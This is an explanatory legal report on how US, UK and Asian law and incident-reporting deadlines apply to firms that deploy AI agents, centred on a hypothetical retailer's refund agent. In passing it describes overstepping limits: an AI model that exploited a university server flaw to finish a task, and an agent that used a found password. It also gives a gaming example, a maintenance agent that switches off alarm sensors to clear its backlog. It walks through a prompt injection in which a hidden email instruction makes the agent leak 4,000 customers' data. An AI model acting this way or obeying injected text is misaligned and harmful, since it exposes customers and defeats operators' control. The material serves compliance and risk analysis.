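The Trump administration wants one national set of AI rules and has spent a year trying to displace state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement, none of which is a statute.

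The December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. These measures can pressure a state without cancelling its laws. Colorado's legislature, not a court or federal agency, removed the duties in the 2024 law.

The administration's most specific legal theory is in the FTC's proposal, where the agency argues that a state cannot force companies to alter truthful AI outputs if doing so would make them deceive consumers under federal law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the argument to the executive order, which used Colorado's original law as an example. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied in its comments that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF's position on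 what a policy statement can do is stronger, because such a statement lacks the force of law. A court could still agree with the FTC that a particular state law conflicts with Section 5. Even then, the theory would hardly affect duties to keep logs or limit access, because those duties don't require an agent to give false answers.

Congress has moved towards a narrower approach. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* on a bipartisan House proposal to override state laws for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast, the current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, as well as general laws. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to go further and let states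 keep any law that protects people better than the bill does.

The bill has not passed, and the Democrats take control of the House in January, so the retailer should plan for state duties to apply. Even if Congress passed the current text, most of the retailer's duties would still apply because it is a deployer. This is less certain for a retailer that builds its own agents, since a court might regard it as a developer too.

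### When an agent enters another firm's system

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to obtain information by exceeding one's authorised access. It also lets victims sue. An agent can create this legal risk without anyone planning it, as when Anthropic's model exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a task.

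The leading case on agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there on the customer's instructions. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant hid that it was an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the first ruling came on 9 March 2026, when a district court ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if Amazon's customers had.

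The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it also mattered that the requests came from the customer's own browser, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon.

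The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider the question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Its ruling is narrow. The judges warned that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They limited the holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its contracts with customers.

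The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but Amazon then filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon alleges that what Perplexity told the appeals court did not match what its own servers did. If Amazon proves that the servers played a larger part than the judges believed, the reasoning that protected Perplexity might no longer apply.

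The August ruling offers little protection to a company that runs an agent for its own purposes. If the agent is a tool, the person or organisation using it is responsible, and a corporation can be the "whoever" in hacking law. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says in its headline that readers might violate that law even though their agent can't. The retailer's agent also runs on servers that connect directly to other companies' systems, so the retailer could not rely on a customer's browser in its defence, as Perplexity did.

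Suppose the refund agent checks deliveries in a courier's online portal. If it uses the retailer's own account and the courier allows automated access, there is no problem. If the courier's terms forbid bots, the retailer may breach its contract, but courts have been reluctant to treat a breach of terms alone as hacking. The risk rises sharply if the courier sends a letter withdrawing permission and the agent keeps logging in. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing its access after such a letter. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling distinguished that case but did not overturn it.

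Liability is harder to determine if a retailer's AI agent finds another company's password in an email and uses it to look up a missing parcel. The access is clearly unauthorised, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intent, and courts have not settled whether a company has that intent when its agent, not the company, chose to use the password. The retailer's defence would be stronger if it had restricted the agent to approved sites and its own credentials, and weaker if its logs showed that the agent had done the same thing before and nobody had stopped it.

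### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

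The accord does not bind ordinary deployers, so a retailer that buys an agent built on one of these companies' models does not have to sign it or hire an auditor. The retailer could ask its supplier whether the model maker will share any audit results, though these would not cover the retailer's own tools and data.

### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of relying on existing law can point to the refund agent, for which the EU AI Act imposes no security duty. Section 5 applies to any agent whose weak security could seriously injure consumers, whether or not it is "high-risk". General laws also spare companies the cost of preparing for detailed rules that legislators then rewrite, as Colorado's did before the state's first law took effect.

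Existing law often works slowly. Rite Aid used facial recognition for about eight years, and the FTC announced its order more than three years after the company stopped. A duty to test the system before deployment might have protected customers much earlier. The FTC can act before harm occurs, but only if it learns about the problem. No general rule requires deployers to report that they use agents or to disclose their tests.

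Coverage is also uneven. An agent with access to customers' financial details is subject to a detailed list of controls if the retailer deploying it issues a store card, but otherwise only to a general standard of fairness. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. A deployer may therefore have to answer to a regulator for a weakness that only the developer could have fixed.

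A new federal statute that copied the EU's approach of regulating by use could again fail to cover the refund agent. Congress could instead extend something like the Safeguards Rule to every large business whose systems can reach sensitive customer data. Companies would know in advance that they had to limit access, keep logs and test their defences, and these duties would apply whether the system with access was an agent or an ordinary program. This would cost more than the present system, mainly for firms outside finance and health that have never had to document their security.

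## What do the United Kingdom and Asian countries require?

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so a deployer's duties there come from data protection, consumer, financial and cybersecurity law. South Korea and China have binding rules on AI, Japan has an AI law without penalties, and Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Data protection laws in all five countries require a firm to secure its customers' data, whether an AI agent or an employee handles it.

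### The UK regulators' common position

The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commission, the data protection regulator still known as the ICO. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of their March 2026 paper, the regulators hold that an organisation's legal responsibility stays the same however autonomous its agent is. If a retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer can't defend itself by showing that nobody told the agent to refuse.

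The regulators followed up on 30 October with a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer, as Meta's Muse does. The retailer doesn't supply such agents, but it will probably receive refund claims they write. Its own agent should treat those claims as untrusted text, like any other email.

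On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor. According to the DRCF (2026), the letter sets out what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", and criticises the government for not publishing a position on how such agents may use public services on citizens' behalf.

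Neither document is a statute, and neither requires a retailer that buys an AI agent to handle refunds to consult a regulator before launch. Data protection law requires consultation only when an impact assessment shows a high risk to people that the firm cannot reduce.

A single agent can still involve several regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the DRCF's example, a retail assistant, could raise issues for all four of its member regulators. For the refund agent, the ICO and the CMA matter most. Ofcom would have a role if, for example, the retailer turned the agent into a shopping assistant that searched many websites, because the Online Safety Act covers search services.

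### Data protection in the UK

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's security duty in its own version, the UK GDPR. The ICO can fine a firm that breaches that duty up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ICO's early report on agents confirmed that this law still fully applies to the personal data they process, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO also warned that letting a model look up documents before it answers can improve accuracy but doesn't stop it from inventing facts. It accepts that how accurate an agent must be depends on the risk of harm. Attaching a fraud warning to the wrong customer, for example, could do much more damage than misstating a jacket's colour.

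The ICO's £14 million fine against the outsourcing company Capita in October 2025 shows how the regulator applies the security duty. Hackers stole data on 6.6 million people from Capita in 2023. An automatic alert appeared within ten minutes of the break-in, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. It had also failed to limit what attackers could do with administrator accounts, although people had pointed out the weakness several times. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a retailer would make the same two mistakes if it gave its agent administrator access and left security alerts unread over a weekend.

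UK law on automated decisions has moved away from the EU's. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed firms to let software alone make decisions that significantly affect people, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the decisions and obtain human intervention. The recruitment agent could reject an applicant in Manchester without a recruiter's involvement, provided these safeguards worked, but the retailer would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to do the same with an applicant in Dublin.

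The ICO has announced a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will affect agents. Courts can take a statutory code into account, so this one will carry more weight than ordinary guidance. The ICO also planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about automated decisions and profiling.

In October 2026 the ICO also made enquiries with firms about AI agents and issued a public call for evidence. Neither step means that anyone has broken the law. If the ICO suspects a breach, it can formally demand information and then issue a preliminary notice with its provisional findings. The firm can reply before the ICO decides whether to order changes or impose a fine.

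A preliminary notice does not always lead to a penalty. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted it and closed the case. A deployer that already has an impact assessment and test results to send will be in a better position if it receives an enquiry about its agent.

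### Consumers and financial customers

Consumer law covers mistakes that involve no personal data. British customers can generally return a faulty product for a full refund within 30 days. Suppose a customer reports a torn jacket after ten days and the agent replies that the retailer only offers exchanges. The reply is misleading, and if the agent sends it to thousands of customers, the retailer has a serious legal problem even though nobody attacked the system. The duty to treat consumers fairly is therefore partly a robustness duty.

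On 9 March 2026, the CMA published practical guidance for businesses that deploy agents. According to Lewis Silkin, the CMA wrote in the accompanying research that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility". The guidance creates no new offences, but since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine firms for breaches of consumer law without going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which is €400 million for the retailer. A fine for misleading refund emails would presumably be far smaller.

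Banks, insurers and other financial firms also answer to the FCA. Its Consumer Duty requires them to seek good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. That harm could include a customer losing savings because a bank's agent followed a hidden instruction to move them. Many larger financial firms must also identify their important services, set a limit on how long each can be disrupted, and show that they can stay within it. If an agent handles payments, the firm has to plan for having to switch it off.

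The FCA applied its approach to agents in late November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice.

An earlier FCA page, published on 2 September, summarises what firms told the FCA about advanced AI and cyber resilience. It introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It also discusses "harness engineering", which largely means system-level defences.

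### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK adopted its general cybersecurity law, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, to implement the EU directive that preceded NIS2. The regulations cover operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and hospitals, as well as larger online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. These organisations must manage the risks to their systems or face fines of up to £17 million. As under NIS2, the retailer would be covered only if it ran an online marketplace.

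The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to data centres, to medium-sized and large companies that manage other firms' IT, and to suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It would also raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) reports that the King's Speech in May confirmed the bill would carry over into the next parliamentary session. It does not appear to have become law yet.

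Incidents involving agents have since influenced the bill. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in September about the summer's incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, including those that Anthropic and AISI had reported. On 12 October the government announced wider measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

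A week later, the UK government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026) criticises the breadth of the new clause, arguing in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even if ministers only intend to investigate incidents, a later government could use the same power differently. Smith's concern is with companies that supply AI. The clause's effect on a hospital or water company that only uses an agent depends largely on the secondary legislation.

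Such organisations already have duties, because the 2018 regulations apply whatever causes a disruption. Suppose a water company's AI maintenance agent, told to clear a backlog of alarms, switches off the sensors that raise them. The company would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against this, just as if an employee had done it. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has issued voluntary advice that organisations run agents in isolated environments with human oversight and tight access controls.

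### Singapore: a voluntary framework and a binding data law

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, one of the first government frameworks written specifically for agents. The framework covers both organisations that build agents and those that buy them.

1. **Assess and limit the risks before deployment.** An organisation considers what data the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. It then restricts the agent's tools and autonomy accordingly, and gives the agent an identity that links it to a responsible person or department.
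2. **Keep people accountable.** The organisation divides responsibility among managers, technical staff, users and suppliers. It decides which actions need human approval, such as irreversible payments, and checks whether the approvals work in practice.
3. **Apply technical controls.** The organisation tests whether the agent completes tasks, follows policy and calls the right tools. It introduces the agent gradually and monitors it afterwards.
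4. **Help users act responsibly.** Users learn what the agent can do and how to report problems, and employees who work with agents receive training. The framework also warns that staff may lose basic skills when agents take over routine work.

The first part of the framework gives the clearest guidance for the refund agent. A payment is harder to reverse than a draft email, so the agent should need approval for large refunds but not for drafts. Neither the framework nor the multinational guidance on agents sets the amount above which a refund needs approval.

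The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) deals with attacks in more detail. It issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024 and published a draft addendum on agents for consultation a year later. The addendum advises a system's owner to map each step of the agent's work and trace where untrusted data could travel. The retailer would start its map with a customer's email and trace the text through the model to the order database and the payment tool. Wherever that text could influence an action, the retailer would add a control or record why none is needed.

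IMDA's framework and the CSA's guidelines are voluntary, but the Personal Data Protection Act is binding. It requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data, and the maximum penalty for larger firms is 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore. If the retailer sold S$50 million of clothes there a year, it could face a penalty of up to S$5 million for a leak through its agent.

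In 2025 Singapore's data protection regulator fined the resort Marina Bay Sands S$315,000 over the theft of about 665,000 loyalty members' data. A mistake during a software migration had left the data exposed. Deployers of agents face a similar risk, because an agent's settings can also change when a supplier moves it to a new platform.

Singapore imposes additional binding rules on two groups. Owners of critical systems, such as power or water networks, have duties under the Cybersecurity Act. Financial institutions must follow the Monetary Authority of Singapore's notices on technology risk and basic cyber hygiene. In November 2025 the authority also proposed guidelines on managing AI risks, including those from agents.

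### South Korea: a binding AI law with a pause on fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places most duties on "AI business operators", which are developers that make and supply AI and businesses that use a developer's AI to offer their own products or services.

The second group resembles the EU's deployers but is narrower. If the retailer opened an online shop in Korea and let its refund agent answer customers, it would belong to this group because it would be offering a service that uses AI. A company that uses AI only for its own internal work is generally a "user", with few duties under the Act. The retailer could therefore be an AI business operator for its refund agent but only a user of the recruitment agent it bought, which is almost the reverse of its position in the EU.

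An operator must tell people in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. It must also label AI-generated content and disclose realistic fakes more clearly. A line at the top of the chat window would probably be enough for the refund agent.

Operators have heavier duties when they provide high-impact AI, which includes systems for medical care, loan decisions, hiring and parts of the energy and transport sectors. They must first check whether their system falls into this class, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If it does, they must:

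- plan for and manage its risks;
- be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically possible;
- protect its users;
- put people in charge of supervising it;
- keep documents that show what they did.

A business that takes over a system from a developer can generally rely on the developer's work if it makes no major change to how the system functions. The law's test is similar to the one in the EU's rules on substantial modification. For example, a recruitment website that adds its own ranking method to a licensed model could no longer assume that the developer's risk plan covers the modified system.

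The Korean Act also requires risk management and safety monitoring throughout the life of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations. This affects a handful of developers at most. Like the EU AI Act, it has no specific duty to protect an ordinary refund agent from prompt injection.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. It applies to an operator that fails to give the advance notice or disobeys an order to correct a violation, and to a foreign company that fails to appoint a required local representative. The government has promised not to impose fines until at least late January 2027, a year after the law took effect. The duties already apply, but during this period the ministry plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

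That fine may be too small to deter a large company, but the Personal Information Protection Act allows much larger ones. The Act requires firms to secure personal data and gives people rights over fully automated decisions. The maximum fine is usually 3% of turnover, but an amendment the National Assembly passed in February 2026 raises it to 10% for the most serious cases.

In August 2025 the privacy regulator fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won after hackers stole data on some 23 million subscribers. The fine was roughly 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. The regulator found that the company had connected its internet-facing and internal networks without adequate access controls, stored server passwords unprotected and left authentication keys unencrypted. SK Telecom has challenged the fine in court. For a Korean firm whose agent can search customer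 records, the privacy law is a greater legal risk than the AI Basic Act.

### China: rules for public services and for networks

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied since August 2023, define any organisation that offers such a service as a "provider", even if it uses another company's model through an API. A retailer that ran its refund agent for customers in Shanghai would probably be a provider, although it would only be a deployer under the EU AI Act. Internal use is exempt, so the measures would not cover a recruitment agent that the public cannot access.

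A provider is responsible for the content its service generates and for the personal data it handles. It must:

- take effective measures to make outputs accurate and reliable;
- keep the service safe, stable and continuous;
- protect what users type, and collect no more personal data than necessary;
- stop illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities;
- offer a way to complain.

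These measures go beyond content rules because they also require providers to keep the service stable. If the retailer's agent crashed repeatedly, or promised refunds that the shop never paid, the authorities could treat that as a failure to provide a safe and reliable service. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an official filing. In practice, local authorities also register many applications built on approved models, so the retailer should ask before launch whether its agent must be registered, even though a refund agent seems unlikely to influence public opinion. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files.

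The Cybersecurity Law applies more broadly because it covers "network operators", which include almost any business with connected computers. Operators must protect their systems under an official grading scheme, name people responsible for security, prepare for incidents and keep network logs for at least six months. These duties would apply to the recruitment agent as well as the refund agent.

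Amendments to that law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added its first article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article imposes no direct duty on businesses, so the new penalties matter more to them. A firm that leaks data on a large scale because it neglected its security duties faces a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. The maximum rises to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if critical infrastructure loses its main functions.

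When these amendments took effect, China had no binding regulation specifically for agents. In March 2026, its national computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had weak default security settings. It advised users to isolate the agent, restrict its access and install add-ons only from trusted sources. This advice is not binding, but Chinese regulators can quickly turn advice into binding rules, so a firm deploying an agent there should check for newer measures before launch.

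As in Korea, data protection law allows the largest fines. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires security measures, lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions and sets a maximum fine of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In 2022 the authorities fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan for violating this law and two others, on data security and network security.

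### Japan: promotion first

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, aims mainly to increase research and use. It covers businesses that develop AI, offer it in products or use it in their work. These businesses should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no security requirements or penalties. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give businesses guidance or advice.

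The non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, give more practical instructions. They distinguish developers, providers and "business users", who correspond closely to the EU's deployers. They advise business users to keep to the purpose the provider intended, take care with the data they enter, maintain security and apply human judgement to the results.

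In Japan, binding security duties come from data protection law. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires businesses to secure personal data and supervise the employees and contractors who handle it. The regulator usually starts with guidance or a recommendation. It can later issue an order, and a company that disobeys one faces a criminal fine of up to 100 million yen.

Regulators took this gradual approach with LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service LINE. In 2023 attackers infected a computer used by a contractor's employee and reached LY's systems through a network that LY shared with the Korean company Naver Cloud. About 520,000 records may have leaked. In March 2024 the data protection regulator recommended improvements, and the communications ministry twice instructed LY to strengthen its security and its control over contractors. LY had to report on its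 progress but paid no fine. An AI agent whose supplier can log in remotely gives attackers a similar route into a firm's systems.

Japan's approach puts promoting AI first, so a careless firm faces few legal consequences until personal data leaks or someone suffers a loss and sues. For example, the country's AI law gives nobody the power to require a shop to set a payment limit for its AI agent.

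### How the main rules compare

| Law or guidance | Binding? | Who it covers | Core duty | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Yes | Organisations that handle personal data | Security appropriate to the risk | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| UK consumer law | Yes | Businesses that deal with consumers | Fair and accurate treatment | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework and CSA guidelines | No | Organisations that build or use AI | Limit, test and supervise agents | None |
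| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Act | Yes | Private organisations that handle personal data | Reasonable security | For larger firms, 10% of turnover in Singapore |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes; no fines until at least late January 2027 | Developers and businesses that offer services using AI | Notice; risk management for high-impact AI | 30 million won |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Yes | Organisations that handle personal data | Secure the data | Usually 3% of turnover; 10% in the gravest cases under the 2026 amendment |
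| China: generative AI measures | Yes | Organisations that offer generative AI to the public | Lawful content and a safe, stable service | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Almost any business with a network | Graded protection and six months of logs | 10 million yuan for the gravest security failures |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Yes, but mostly general aims | Businesses that develop, offer or use AI | Cooperate with government policy | None |
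| Japan: Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Yes | Businesses that handle personal data | Secure the data and supervise contractors | 100 million yen for disobeying an order |

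## Whom must a deployer tell after an incident, and how fast?

A deployer may have to report the same failure to several authorities, with deadlines that start at different times. The GDPR gives a firm three days from when it becomes aware of a leak of personal data. Under the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company's deadline starts only when it decides that an incident matters to investors. The retailer could therefore face a deadline in Dublin while it has none in Chicago.

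### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The provider normally investigates the cause and makes the formal report. Its other customers' systems may also have the same fault.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, sets these outer limits for the formal report:

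- two days for a widespread infringement, which harms people in several EU countries, or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days if someone has died;
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

A provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and may not wait for the last day. It may send an incomplete report first.

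The time limits run from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's awareness may count only when the deployer makes the report, or it may also start the provider's time limit. If it does start the provider's limit, a deployer that waited a week to tell its provider would leave the provider only eight of its 15 days. Providers will probably want contracts that require deployers to alert them within hours.

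A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's duties under Article 73. The Act does not specify how long the deployer must keep trying. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. Under the draft, a deployer's duty to inform others "immediately" also means informing them within 24 hours.

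This guidance is not final. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have come out. The draft contains blanks, including one in its list of reasons for treating a provider as unreachable.

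Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the reporting duty should not affect recruitment systems until 2 December 2027.

For a recruitment agent, the most likely serious incident is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission's draft would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale", because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so a retailer whose agent had wrongly rejected twelve people could not be sure whether it had to report.

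The limit also works against one purpose of the duty, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes as warning authorities early. A fault that has affected twelve applicants at one retailer may be affecting thousands at other firms that use the same software. The retailer would probably still have to suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authority under Article 26's separate rule on risks.

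Some operators report less under the AI Act because other laws already require equivalent reports. For high-risk systems in energy and water, and for some financial uses, the Commission expects AI Act reports only of fundamental rights violations. In one of its examples, an AI system that rations electricity systematically cuts off low-income areas. The AI Act's reporting rules cover that discrimination, while NIS2's rules cover an ordinary outage.

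Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### The deadlines side by side

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time limit |
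|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (not yet applicable) | Deployer of a high-risk system, to the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Identifying a serious incident | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet applicable) | Provider, or a deployer that cannot reach it, to the authorities | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
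| GDPR | Controller, to the data protection authority | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
| NIS2 | Covered organisations, to the national response team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a notification; final report one month after the notification |
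| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Awareness of the incident and its classification as major | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report one month after the update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, to the national response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | Awareness of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or one month after notification of an incident |
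| UK GDPR | Controller, to the ICO | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, with the same exception as the GDPR; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
| UK network and information systems regulations | Covered operators, to their regulator | Awareness of an incident with a significant effect on the service | 72 hours |
| US state breach laws | Businesses, to affected residents and often the attorney general | Usually discovery of the breach | 30 days for residents in California and New York; no fixed number in Illinois |
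| SEC disclosure rule | Listed companies, in a public filing | Deciding that an incident is material | 4 business days |
| New York financial regulation | Licensed firms, to the state regulator | Determining that a reportable incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after an extortion payment |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Covered financial firms, to the FTC | Discovery of a breach affecting at least 500 consumers | 30 days |
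| HIPAA | Healthcare providers and insurers, to patients and the health department | Discovery of the breach | 60 days; small breaches go to the department once a year |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (pending) | Covered operators, to CISA | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for payments |
| Singapore's data protection law | Organisations, to the regulator | Assessing that a breach is notifiable | 3 calendar days |
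| South Korea's data protection law | Organisations, to affected people and, in larger or graver cases, the regulator | Awareness of a leak | 72 hours |
| Japan's data protection law | Businesses, to the regulator and affected people | Awareness of a notifiable leak | About 3 to 5 days for a first report; 30 days for a full one, or 60 after an attack |
| China's incident-reporting measures | Network operators, to the authorities | Discovery of a relatively major incident | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

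Under the GDPR, a firm is "aware" of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An unexplained alert does not start the 72-hour reporting period, though the firm must investigate it promptly. If the firm's software supplier processes the data, the supplier must report a breach to the firm without undue delay, and the firm's 72 hours normally start when it receives that report.

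A company cannot postpone a reporting deadline by delaying its assessment of an incident. The SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Singapore's regulator generally expects companies to finish their assessment within 30 days.

The federal critical-infrastructure rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October. CISA had missed its legal deadline of October 2025. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though it encourages others to do so. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley,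 treats the review as companies' last chance to comment.

CISA's final rule could cover firms that do not think of themselves as infrastructure. The 2024 proposal covered many large companies in 16 broad sectors, one of which includes shopping centres and other commercial sites. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, so the retailer's parent should check the final text.

### The refund agent leaks 4,000 order histories

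Suppose the refund agent can search every order and email anyone. It follows an instruction hidden in a customer's email and sends an outsider the names, addresses and order histories of 4,000 customers. Of these, 2,300 live in the EU, 900 in the UK, 600 in Singapore and 200 in Illinois.

- **Hour 0, Tuesday 09:00.** The agent reads the email, searches the order database and sends the file.
- **Hour 1.** An alert reports an unusual number of searches. A supervisor stops the agent and cancels its credentials. The retailer suspects a leak but has not confirmed one.
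- **Hour 4, Tuesday 13:00.** The security team finds the outgoing message and opens the attachment. The retailer is now aware of the breach, so the 72-hour clocks start in the EU and the UK.
- **Hour 24, Wednesday 09:00.** The team has counted the victims by country. Singapore requires notification of any breach that affects at least 500 people, so its three-day clock starts.
- **Hour 28, Wednesday 13:00.** If the retailer ran an online marketplace covered by a national NIS2 law, and the incident counted as significant, its early warning would be due.
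- **Hour 76, Friday 13:00.** The retailer must have notified the ICO and an EU data protection authority, presumably Ireland's. It can supply missing details later. A full NIS2 notification would be due at the same time.
- **End of Saturday.** The Singapore deadline expires.

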